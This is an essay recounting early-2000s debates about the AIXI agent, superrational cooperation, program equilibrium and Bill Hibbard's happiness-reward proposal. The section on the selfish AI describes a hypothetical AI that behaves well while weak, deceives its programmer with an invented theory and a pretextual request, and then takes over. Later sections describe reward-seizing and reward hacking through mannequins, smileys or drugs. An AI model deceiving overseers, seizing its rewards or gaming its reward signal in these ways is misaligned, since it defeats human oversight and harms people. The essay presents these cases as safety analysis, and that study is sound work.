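Early in 2003 Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Legg argued about AIXI on the AGI list. Goertzel was building an AI system called Novamente, and Yudkowsky wanted to persuade him that he was not ready to create anything more intelligent than a human. Yudkowsky drew two arguments from Hutter's theory. He claimed that AIXItl would fail at a fair task that people could solve. He also proposed AIXI as a test for anyone's ideas about safe AI, because a plan that would end in disaster with AIXI must be missing something.

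Hutter's exposition of AIXI and AIXItl is dated 17 January 2003, so a convenient account of the theory had only just appeared. By 20 May, Yudkowsky was referring members of another mailing list to the discussion.

### Legg's guess about Gödel

Before describing the task, Yudkowsky listed the conditions it met. It was physically possible, intuitively fair and similar to important real-world situations. Only reward counted as success, so nobody could say that AIXItl had merely pursued a different goal. The human contestant also had to respect AIXItl's limits on program length and computing time.

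Legg guessed that the task was a mathematics quiz in which AIXItl would judge whether statements were true and earn a reward for each right answer. It would fail on statements like those Kurt Gödel had used to prove that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Legg found his own guess "too Penrose like", a reference to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can do something no computer can.

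Yudkowsky agreed that this was the wrong idea. Gödel's theorem implies that the unprovable statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional itself. People believe ordinary mathematics is consistent only because nobody has found a contradiction yet. That belief comes from induction on experience, which AIXItl excels at. AIXItl would probably begin the quiz with something like a standard formal system. After losing reward on a Gödel statement, it would move to a more complex rule that counted such statements as true. Eventually it would learn whatever rule the examiner used, if the rule fitted within its limits.

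He even expected AIXItl to beat humans by a wide margin. A person who had learned to call every such statement true would fail on one about himself, such as "this person will never call this statement true", which becomes false once he calls it true.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The only possible opponent in Legg's quiz is the examiner, who gives every contestant the same answers. In Yudkowsky's task, the contestant plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, the contestant's reward is as follows:

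| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Contestant defects | 5 | 1 |

Two exact copies that receive the same inputs will make the same choice, so the rewards of 0 and 5 can never occur. A contestant who sees this will compare 3 with 1 and cooperate.

AIXItl's ratings estimate the expected reward in AIXI's formula, so the formula indicates how AIXItl would approach the game. The candidate programs take each possible action as an input instead of computing it. If one of them includes a description of the other player, that description computes the copy's move from what the copy has seen, which does not include AIXItl's present move. Replacing "cooperate" with "defect" in the formula therefore changes AIXItl's move but not the copy's.

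The description must also be a crude one. AIXItl itself needs far more than the *t* steps per cycle that it allows each program, so no program it considers can run the copy in full. *The Problem with AIXI*, a mock dialogue on LessWrong, makes this point about AIXItl's twins in general. The best AIXItl can do is assign some probability *p* to the copy's cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth

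$$5p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 4p$$

Defecting comes out ahead by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is. The copy does the same calculation, both defect, and each gets 1.

Yudkowsky set the task for AIXItl because the ideal AIXI is uncomputable, so no physical world could contain a copy of it. AIXItl is finite, and a large enough universe could contain two.

### Could AIXItl learn to cooperate?

The calculation assumes that in every program AIXItl considers, the other player's move is independent of its own. Hutter's definitions do not require this. Paul Christiano notes in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that two models can predict AIXI's experience equally well and still lead it to different actions, if they differ on what would follow a different output. In the copy game, one very short program gives a reward of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, as though the other player always made the same move as AIXItl.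 The limits on AIXItl do not exclude this program, because it does not describe the copy.

Let *w* be the weight of this mirror program, and let the copy cooperate with probability *p*, regardless of AIXItl's move, in all the others. Cooperating is worth 3*w* + 3*p*(1 − *w*), and defecting is worth *w* + (1 + 4*p*)(1 − *w*). Cooperation wins when

$$w > \frac{1+p}{3+p}$$

The threshold probability lies between a third and a half, so an AIXItl that assigns a probability above one half to facing a mirror will cooperate.

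Repeated play makes this easier. Suppose AIXItl has defected in every round so far and 100 rounds remain. Its experience fits both a mirror, which always makes the same move as AIXItl, and an opponent that always defects. If it tries cooperating, it loses 1 in that round against a constant defector, but against a mirror it gains 2 in each of the 100 rounds if it keeps cooperating. The trial is worthwhile if the mirror has a weight above 1/201, or about 0.5%. The copy will make the same trial in the same round, and the reward of 3 rules out the constant defector. A real AIXItl would consider many other programs, but it might well learn to cooperate in this way without representing its opponent as a copy.

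Yudkowsky told Goertzel that, as far as he could tell, AIXI could not solve problems of this class "even in principle". This claim is too strong for the repeated game, but it fits a single round, in which the contestant has no history of matching moves and has to infer the match from the fact that the other player is a copy. A person can make that inference, but AIXItl could make it only if its earlier experience had made the mirror program likely, for example if a trusted teacher had told it that the other player would make the same move.

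Hutter seems to have thought that experience would close such gaps. According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed this with him, he expected an agent to form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera. The commenter made an exception for the part of the machine that produces and stores the actions, which is the part a contestant needs to understand in the copy game.

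### Is cooperating with a copy rational?

Many game theorists would say that AIXItl is right to defect in the single round, because it can't change the copy's move and defecting gives it a better result whichever move the copy makes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" for the idea that a player should cooperate because a similar reasoner will reach the same conclusion. On the AGI list, Dai doubted that game theorists accepted this idea and asked why more advanced minds would use it.

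Yudkowsky answered with a principle he called the Golden Law. He gave a short version in *Status of Superrationality* (Yudkowsky, 2003). Sufficiently similar decision processes return the same or correlated outputs, wherever they run. An agent should therefore choose as though it controlled the output of the mathematical object that its decision process embodies, and with it the output of every machine that embodies the same object. He credited Dai with a simpler formulation, in which an agent compares the state of the whole multiverse given one choice with its state given the other.

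The principle also applies to imperfect copies. Suppose the other player matches the contestant's move with probability *c*. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*c*, and defecting has an expected payoff of *c* + 5(1 − *c*), or 5 − 4*c*. Yudkowsky had written that the correlation must be "sufficient". With these payoffs, it is sufficient if *c* is greater than 5/7, about 71%, because cooperating then has the higher expected payoff.

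Hal Finney, another participant in the May discussion, explained why this didn't settle the matter by comparing it to Newcomb's paradox, in which a being that predicts people's choices makes those who take one box richer than those who take two. At the moment of choice, taking the second box can only add money, so in Finney's view most game theorists considered it rational to take both and accepted that irrational people would do better. Yudkowsky replied that game theorists had not caught up, and stated "for the record" that he disagreed with their consensus. He pointed out that people who took the actions he recommended got the highest payoffs.

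Yudkowsky is right about the copy game if programs are judged by reward alone, which was the standard he had set. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two AIXItls get 1 each. But this score measures little, because a program that ignores its input and always cooperates also gets 3 against its copy, even though it would do worse than AIXItl nearly everywhere else.

The two contestants in the comparison also face different opponents, since the human plays a human and AIXItl plays an AIXItl. Hutter's theory assumes that the environment is the same whichever agent enters it, and his guarantee for AIXItl compares programs on that basis. If AIXItl took the human's place against the human's copy, it would defect and collect 5. The copy game therefore doesn't contradict Hutter's theorem, but it shows that the assumption of a common environment fails whenever other agents respond to what kind of agent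 they are dealing with.

Some readers thought such games proved nothing. One LessWrong commenter called them "cherry-picked" and argued that for every game that rewards some feature of a decision theory, another penalises it. Another replied that the prisoner's dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. The reply has some merit, because software is easy to copy and an agent that may meet copies of itself needs a good strategy for this game.

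### Soares's game and its objectors

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, extended the criticism from copies to agents that rewrite themselves. He described a toy game in which a player does best by changing its own program to commit itself in advance. AIXItl loses if its output controls only its motors, because it cannot make that change. An engineer could connect the output to the memory that holds the program, but Soares argued that the result would no longer be AIXItl. Hutter's theory explains little about an agent that chooses its own new code, and such an agent might not even keep a model of its environment.

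One objector agreed that this agent would do badly, since it would probably overwrite itself with something useless before it learned how the machine worked. But he thought any agent without detailed prior knowledge would have the same trouble, and that the program that wins Soares's game does so because its designer knew the rules. Another objector proposed running AIXItl on a virtual machine. Each of its outputs would be a program for the robot to run, and the robot would restore AIXItl from a backup when the program finished. AIXItl could then rewrite the robot's code and remain AIXItl, although something in the environment might still damage the backup.

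Soares granted that someone could probably make a variant work, but he considered this a backwards way to study self-modification when researchers could use a simple model designed for it. He wanted to show that AIXItl would fall short of an ideal agent even if someone could build it. The objections don't refute this more modest claim. The virtual machine works because its designer, who understands that AIXItl is a program in a physical computer, has arranged the backup in advance.

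### Programs that read each other's code

Yudkowsky's later work gave cooperation between programs a firmer basis. He, Christiano and four other researchers studied a prisoner's dilemma played once between programs that can read each other's source code. They presented the results in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) and a companion paper, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues).

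The simplest solution, a program called CliqueBot, dates from the 1980s. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If one person submits CliqueBot, the other can do no better than to submit it too, because CliqueBot defects against any different program, which then gets at most 1. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium. CliqueBot solves the copy game with a single comparison of code, but it defects against a CliqueBot written slightly differently.

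FairBot is more flexible. It looks for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. If they tried to simulate each other, they would never finish, because each simulation would contain another. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 avoids this problem. It states that if arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of *X*, then *X* is true", then it can prove *X*.

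Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and *B* the statement that the second does. A proof of *A* would make the second FairBot cooperate, so *B* would be true. A proof of *B* would likewise make *A* true. With □ for "arithmetic can prove", it follows that

$$\Box(A\wedge B)\rightarrow(A\wedge B)$$

Arithmetic can prove this line from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem it can then prove *A* and *B* themselves, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first obtained this result in 2012. It doesn't require the two programs to be identical. LaVictoire and colleagues note that a version limited to proofs up to a certain length also works if the limit is high enough.

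FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as arithmetic proves only true statements. But it cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Before cooperating, PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The table shows each program's reward under the payoffs used above.

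| Program | Against its copy | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, which may seem unkind, by comparing the bot to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and put the patient in hospital, but it "cooperates" by staying mild. Nobody feels obliged to infect friends in return.

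These results support part of what Yudkowsky had argued in 2003. Programs can cooperate in a single game and still be rational by the ordinary standard of game theory, since neither designer would gain by switching to another program. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, so cooperation isn't the only stable outcome. But the programs rely on reading each other's code, whereas a player following the Golden Law acts on similarity alone. Hofstadter's view was that knowing the other player is similar is enough, which LaVictoire and colleagues call controversial, "to say the least".

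### The selfish AI

On the AGI list, Yudkowsky also used the copy game to show that he knew what he was talking about. He told Goertzel that he had seen AIXI's weakness as soon as he read its definition, using a theory he had explained to only two other people. Goertzel could check the copy game example without examining the theory. Yudkowsky argued that if the example held up, Goertzel should give some credit to the conclusions he could not check.

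The most important of these conclusions was about morality. Yudkowsky held that a good AI needs a body of information far too long to arise by chance. The AI's designers would have to transfer this information from existing humans or recreate the conditions of human evolution with impossible precision. He admitted that this argument came from unpublished work. His correct observation about the prisoner's dilemma is some evidence that he understood Hutter's equations, but it is very weak evidence for his claim about the structure of human morality.

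Goertzel agreed that morality in AI was a deep problem, but he did not think Yudkowsky had shown that an AI had no real chance of turning out moral by accident. He expected to learn what he needed by experimenting with real AI systems, and accepted that he might find a systematic theory was necessary. He added that Legg was more hopeful about learning from mathematics. Goertzel thought theory would become really useful only once it developed alongside practical work.

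Yudkowsky replied that experience might not reveal the need for a theory until it was too late. He imagined a programmer who believes that all morality comes from rational self-interest and that AI systems improve no faster than linearly. The programmer builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests and punishes it whenever it misbehaves. While the AI depends on him for information, it finds cooperation worthwhile, so it seems to be learning what he hoped.

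Later the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that the programmer is wrong on both points. It also knows what deception is, because he had to explain it to explain why people cooperate. It invents an appealing theory of future trade between humans and machines and presents it as its latest thinking. It asks permission to experiment with protein synthesis, supposedly to design a better antibiotic that will earn money for everyone. A year later it has converted the solar system into computing hardware. Yudkowsky wrote "a year" as a concession to Goertzel and thought the real time would be much shorter.

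The example shows why good behaviour can be poor evidence of sincerity. Suppose an observer thinks an AI is equally likely to be selfish or sincere. If both kinds behave perfectly while they are weak, a thousand days of good behaviour do not change the odds. Even if a selfish AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misbehaving each day, a thousand days of good behaviour would still leave a probability of about 27% that the AI was selfish.

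If the AI's abilities grow slowly, it will probably attempt some deceptions before it is good at them, and the programmer may catch one and learn from it. Goertzel disagreed with Yudkowsky about how quickly an AI would improve. Experimenters can also study how an AI works as well as how it behaves, and Goertzel said that his team understood Novamente's workings far better than he understood AIXI's. He accepted that a silent failure of this kind could happen but saw nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that gave even a rough probability. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could prove it formally, because it depended on the mistakes people tend to make, but added that every error about AI morality he had come across could lead to it.

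### The acid test and the "practice loss"

Yudkowsky complained that people could always defend an informal design by appealing to something they had not mentioned. When he argued that reinforcement alone would not make an AI friendly, for example, Bill Hibbard answered that he was ignoring an algorithm for assigning credit over time. AIXI's definition leaves no parts unmentioned, so Yudkowsky called it "an acid test of your intuitions". If someone approved of AIXI as readily as Novamente, he could use the definition to show that their intuitions were wrong.

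Yudkowsky then asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's stated strategy would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and that Goertzel had not noticed. Yudkowsky said that he had one such loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it. Goertzel could continue to work on Novamente, but would have to admit that he was not ready to create a superhuman AI yet.

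Goertzel's strategy, as Yudkowsky summarised it, included giving an AI the right feedback on moral questions and reinforcing good behaviour. AIXI trained this way would learn very accurately what its teachers reward. It would also have a reason to take control of the rewards once it could, as Dai had argued the year before.

Goertzel neither accepted nor refused the challenge. He wrote that he had not thought hard about AIXI and was typing his emails between more urgent tasks, including a funding meeting and a paper on gene networks. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was weak evidence of what he and his colleagues would notice in a system they worked on every day. Yudkowsky answered that he had not thought very hard about AIXI either. He took Goertzel's lack of time as further evidence that Goertzel was not ready, since being overworked would not protect anyone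 from the consequences of a mistake.

The acid test works well for general claims. AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent will become moral when people teach it well. A designer can still reply that his own system is different. Yudkowsky expected that reply and found it exasperating, but it is legitimate if the designer can name the feature that makes the difference and explain why it helps. The test is useful because it makes designers look for such a feature.

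Yudkowsky also drew the stronger conclusion that anyone who couldn't spot the deadly structure in AIXI didn't know how to create safe structure in Novamente. This doesn't follow, because a person may understand a program he has built and still miss the implications of an unfamiliar equation, especially in half an hour. Passing the test wouldn't have proved much either, since a plan that worked for AIXI could fail on a physical machine, whose memory and wiring are part of the world it acts on.

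Interest in using AIXI this way continued after the argument. Yudkowsky (2015) called AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", comparing it to the idealised objects that physics students study first. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety*, a 2014 article, recommends AIXI-like models as a way to find safety problems before anyone can build the machines concerned. It cites a precedent in computer security, where researchers began to study how programs leak confidential data after Butler Lampson described the problem in 1973. Hutter came to a similar view about method. He, Cohen and their colleagues regard safety analysis without a well-defined algorithm as hand-waving.

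Yudkowsky had, however, promised Goertzel a demonstration. In 2012 a LessWrong commenter complained that Yudkowsky had been given nine years to prove mathematically that AIXI was dangerous. Shulman acknowledged that nobody had proved what an AIXI built in the real world would do. The formal results about the delusion box had come only in 2011, from other researchers.

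## Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, who had told Yudkowsky that he was ignoring an algorithm for assigning credit, had a safety plan to build superintelligent machines that learn from reward, as AIXI does, and to make human happiness the reward. He and Yudkowsky argued about it in 2003 and again in 2006. They often treated two separate questions as one: whether such a machine could tell a happy person from a picture of one, and whether it would care about the difference.

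### The proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a 2001 column in the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard predicted intelligent machines within about a hundred years. He expected them to run on internet servers and talk with billions of people at once. A person can know about 200 others well, but a machine that knew everyone could follow the workings of society in a detail that sociologists can only estimate with statistics. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, Hibbard considered this the real threat, because such a machine could manipulate society in ways that people would never understand.

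Hibbard didn't think rules would protect anyone. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots that obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Hibbard argued that laws are ambiguous, so somebody has to interpret them. If the machines judge their own cases, the laws are no safeguard, and the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges.

Hibbard proposed to shape the machines' values instead. Animals learn because outcomes such as food and pain reinforce or discourage their behaviour, and he used the word "emotions" for the values behind this learning. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this ability into a more intelligent machine, so that people's happiness reinforced its behaviour and their unhappiness discouraged it. The machine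 would also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as rewards, to keep it from sacrificing people's long-term happiness for brief pleasure.

Hutter's theory leaves open how the environment calculates the reward. Hibbard's recogniser fills that gap, but somebody still has to decide how to combine the happiness of many people, and Hibbard saw that the obvious formula, the average, was dangerous. Suppose nine people have a happiness of 0.8 and a tenth has 0.1. The average is 0.73. If the unhappy person dies, the average among the living rises to 0.8, so a machine that maximises it has a reason to kill him. Hibbard took as his model a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

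By 2006 he had turned this into more definite rules. The machine would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and have no incentive to change the number of people. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the tenth person's death now lowers the average from 0.73 to 0.72. The rules can conflict. Unless the machine abolishes death, everyone born will eventually count as maximally unhappy, which gives it a reason to prevent births.

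Hibbard wanted the machines to have no innate values that served their own interests. He accepted that they would acquire some such values, such as improving their own predictions, because better predictions would help them make people happy. He considered these acquired values safe because they would remain subordinate to the innate value of human happiness.

He also wanted the law to require all this. Bill Joy, a computer scientist, had called for a ban on intelligent machines. Hibbard thought voters would never give up the prospect of wealth without work, but would support rules on the machines' values, just as they support safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

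### The critique of May 2003

Hibbard (2003) attacked the Singularity Institute's guidelines in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, which he posted to both SL4 and the AGI list on 9 May 2003. His main complaint was that the institute ignored politics. He also objected that its recommendations used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich organisation could interpret them to suit itself. The institute's definition of friendliness required an AI to understand most human minds in depth, which only a superintelligence could do. Hibbard asked what values would guide the AI's learning before it reached that level.

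Yudkowsky replied within hours, conceding that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete". A finished theory, he wrote, would have to specify how to teach the AI and describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. Until the AI matured, he would keep it from meddling in the world and trust its programmers' judgement over the AI's.

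Hibbard had an advantage here because he could name a starting value that engineers might build and inspectors might check. He explained on 11 May that he would leave the machine's reasoning alone, apart from making sure that it was accurate and that the machine's teachers were well-adjusted people. He thought safety depended on the machine's values. In his view, the institute was trying to control an AI's thoughts because it had put parts of a theory of intelligence into its theory of safety. For example, one guideline required the AI to model the process that had created it, which he thought any sufficiently intelligent machine would do anyway.

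Their dispute stemmed from a disagreement about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky held that learning from reward follows from Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities based on evidence. Hibbard held that learning came first and that brains evolved reasoning to solve the "credit assignment problem" of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. He cited the human brain and Solomonoff induction as evidence that reinforcement learning is the essence of intelligence. AIXI doesn't settle which comes first, because Hutter's equation combines reasoning and learning from reward.

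### Mannequins, a drug and a baby's love

Later that month Yudkowsky asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a good outcome. He said every advocate of AI regulation had so far failed this challenge. Hibbard proposed a rule on 29 May. His draft required any machine that learns and performs more than about 10¹⁵ operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. An algorithm trained by experts in human behaviour would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

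Yudkowsky replied the same day that a drug he called "euphoride" would satisfy this measure, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the AI would appear to work as long as it lacked the means to replace people with mannequins or calculated that it would lose the fight. His selfish AI similarly cooperates only while it is weak.

If the machine adds up the happiness it recognises, a quintillion contented mannequins count for over 150 million times as much as the six billion or so people alive in 2003. It would therefore try to replace people with mannequins even if its chance of success were one in a million. Averaging happiness removes the advantage of numbers, but the machine would still gain reward by replacing real people who average 0.7 with mannequins that score 1.

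Hibbard made his best argument in his reply of 30 May. He wrote that a tight loop between stimulus and response has nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent machine, he argued, learns a model of the world and uses it to predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would find that happiness goes with family, food and shelter, exercise, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He wrote that a baby first loves its mother for simple things like warmth, milk and smiles, and develops a rich set of values about her as it learns. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and that nothing in his model of the world suggested drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

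Hibbard described a machine that predicts how its actions will affect its values and acts accordingly. Such a machine values family life as a source of happy faces, and family life loses its importance if the machine finds a more efficient source. People who begin with simple rewards do come to care about others for their own sake, and a machine that learns by reinforcement might do the same, because reinforcement strengthens whatever tendencies preceded the reward, and affection for people could be one of them. But Hibbard had argued that a machine's acquired interests would be safe because they stay subordinate to the innate value. That would make its regard for family and freedom subordinate too, whereas if acquired values can become independent, its acquired self-interest may not be safe.

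The example of his wife has a similar weakness. Hibbard would refuse the tape recording because he cares about her and her voice is evidence of how she is, but the draft rule made the voice itself the value.

Hibbard also replied that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any definition of values in terms of things a machine can observe. That is largely right, and it explains why the institute had trouble producing definitions of its own, but it doesn't make the definition in the draft rule safe. Yudkowsky said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture as "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

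### Whether to trust elected government

Hibbard argued for regulation because of who would own the dangerous machines. They would run on computers that cost five billion dollars, which only corporations and governments could afford. These owners would choose profit or military power as the machines' values unless a strong public movement forced them to do otherwise. Even well-meaning researchers would lose control of their work, because their employers would own it or a government would seize it, as the American government had done with cryptography research in the 1970s.

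Yudkowsky worried that someone who believes AI systems simply do what they are told might destroy the world by mistake, though few people want to do so on purpose. He argued that because nobody knows how to install values in an AI, a fight over whose values to install is a fight over "who gets to commit suicide". He also knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

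Goertzel thought the two men were picturing different speeds of progress. If a single system improves itself suddenly, governments have no time to act, whereas gradual progress leaves room for inspection and review. Hibbard agreed. He thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and that years or decades more would pass before intelligence grew very fast, partly because judgement takes experience to mature. He wrote that regulation would come too late if he was wrong about this timing, but that otherwise frightened voters would demand action, and the only choice would be between regulation and a ban, which he considered unenforceable.

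Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement, but his draft is more specific than anything else in the exchange. In the strict version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the threshold, with exemptions for harmless uses. Chips would contain circuits to detect large clusters, and would stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among the designers of illegal projects, and treaties would extend the controls abroad. A milder version would license private projects, place inspectors in their design teams and make the designers prove that they complied.

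Hibbard listed ways the plan could fail, including a design that reached human intelligence with far less computing power than he had assumed. He proposed restricting the sale of chips that performed more than about 10¹² operations per second. Ordinary phones now exceed that limit, and a single data-centre chip can reach his threshold for a whole machine.

The argument about competence then became one about democracy. Samantha Atkins, another member of SL4, thought it absurd to trust the general public with such a matter and complained that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy". He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not grasp how little it knew, and he called Hibbard's draft an example of a fatal mistake democracy could make. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would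 have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. In the version of *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* on his website, Hibbard (2003) later added that the institute's contempt for ordinary people reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Yudkowsky's criticism is strong against the clause of the draft that prescribes a particular reward by law, because every large project would then share any mistake in that reward. The rest of the plan doesn't depend on the happiness measure. Inspectors, licences and a burden of proof on designers would be useful against accidents as well as against selfish owners, provided that somebody can judge whether a design is safe. Yudkowsky doubted that government inspectors could do so, but he had no other way to stop careless projects. Hibbard raised the same problem with the institute's next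 theory in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), where he asked how a system that declined to create a superintelligence would prevent others from creating one.

### The smiling faces of 2006

In 2005 Hibbard criticised Yudkowsky's new proposal that an AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want and act on it. Yudkowsky had mocked in passing plans based on expressions of happiness, describing a system that covers the universe with little smiling faces. Hibbard noticed that the same document relied on the AI to recognise human screams as a sign that something had gone wrong. He asked why the institute's system could read human emotions if nobody else's system could.

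In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure and asked whether an AI hard-wired in this way would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had gone straight from Hibbard's proposal to a story about a failed neural network, and said he had never proposed to use one. He also said that Yudkowsky had assumed an implementation too poor to make distinctions that any human finds trivial, and that he had himself replaced the 2001 design in 2004.

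In the story, the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest, then train the network on half of them. It classifies the other half perfectly, but the Pentagon reports that in its own tests the network does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky (2008) retold the story in his blog post *Magical Categories*, adding that he had never found its source and that it might not be true. It still illustrates a real problem, because success on examples from one setting does not guarantee success in another.

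In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) made the complaint about neural networks more general. Reinforcement learning is a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and Hibbard named Legg and Hutter among the researchers who use it. He wrote that Yudkowsky had confused this framework with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. He also accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

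Yudkowsky had already answered the first charge by repeating his complaint about informal designs, whose authors can always appeal to some other algorithm. He would have liked to use AIXI as his example, but explaining it would have taken too much space.

AIXI would have been the better example. It contains no neural network, and no agent learns more from the same evidence, so Hibbard could not have blamed the algorithm. If AIXI received its reward from Hibbard's recogniser, it would learn in great detail what people are and what makes them happy. It would also learn which sights and sounds the recogniser scores highest, and it would pursue those.

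The two also argued over whether it was fair to quote the old design. Yudkowsky said he had singled Hibbard out because the passage had appeared in a peer-reviewed AI journal, but *Computer Graphics* is not an AI journal and Hibbard calls his text a column. Yudkowsky offered to mention the 2004 design in a footnote and link to Hibbard's reply, and admitted he would be offended if anyone presented *Creating Friendly AI* as his current view. Hibbard disowned the hard-wiring but was still not sure that it would inevitably end badly.

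### Telling a person from a picture

Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning led to a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky answered on 12 June that he meant friendliness, and that any AI could tell a smiley from a smile. A program can do that by comparing the pixels of the two images. He was asking whether the AI would *classify* them as its makers wanted, and an image contains no label for its class.

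A tiny example shows why training data leaves this open. A picture of four pixels, each black or white, can take 16 forms. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those 16 pictures into "smile" and "not a smile". If a trainer labels ten of them, 64 ways of sorting still agree with every label. For any picture the trainer hasn't labelled, 32 of these say "smile" and 32 say "not a smile". The labels alone therefore settle nothing about a new picture, and the learner has to prefer some rules to others before it sees any data. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so the number of possible rules is

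$$2^{2^{65536}}$$

Solomonoff's predictor makes this choice by preferring short programs. For a handful of smiling photographs, a rule about curved shapes may well be shorter than a rule about contented people. Trainers can eliminate the rule about curved shapes by including dolls and drawings as negative examples. But a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody will think to show it one or correct it for making one. Once it can make them in vast numbers, the reward from them will outweigh its makers' frowns.

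Hibbard reasonably replied that people constantly rely on agreement about categories, and that almost everyone agrees a tiny smiley is not a human being. A machine rewarded for classifying things as people do will learn to match that consensus wherever it exists. Hibbard built his 2004 design around this idea. One set of learning processes would recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with its classifications. Another would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for the happiness that the first set recognised.

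For ordinary objects he was probably right, because human categories are regular enough for people to learn from one another. Consensus is less useful for things that nobody has encountered. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support caused a national dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not have taught an AI whether switching off her life support was murder, since the question had never arisen. A superintelligence would create such cases constantly. The 2004 design is also circular, because the people who correct the machine are those it already recognises as people. If it ever accepted a mannequin as a person, the mannequin's recorded approval would count as evidence.

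### Whether it would care

In the comments on *Magical Categories*, Legg agreed that rewarding a machine for happy faces was a poor idea, because the goal was too shallow to reflect its makers' intention. But he thought that the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions might be the key to intelligence, and his and Hutter's measure gives a high score only to agents that have it. He wrote that a superintelligence might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but it would not do so by mistaking faces for happy people.

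Legg's comment resolves the contradiction Hibbard had complained about. A machine can know how a mannequin differs from a person and still prefer the mannequin if both earn reward. Better perception makes the problem worse, because a machine that never confuses smiles with happiness will pursue smiles more precisely. Better recognition would help with some of Yudkowsky's examples more than others.

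| What earns reward | What else would earn it | Would accurate recognition prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Anything shaped like a smile | Molecular smileys | Yes |
| Humanlike faces, voices and movements | Mannequins | Yes |
| Agreement that sounds human | Tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" | Yes |
| Real people who look and sound happy | A drug, or surgery that fixes a permanent smile | No |

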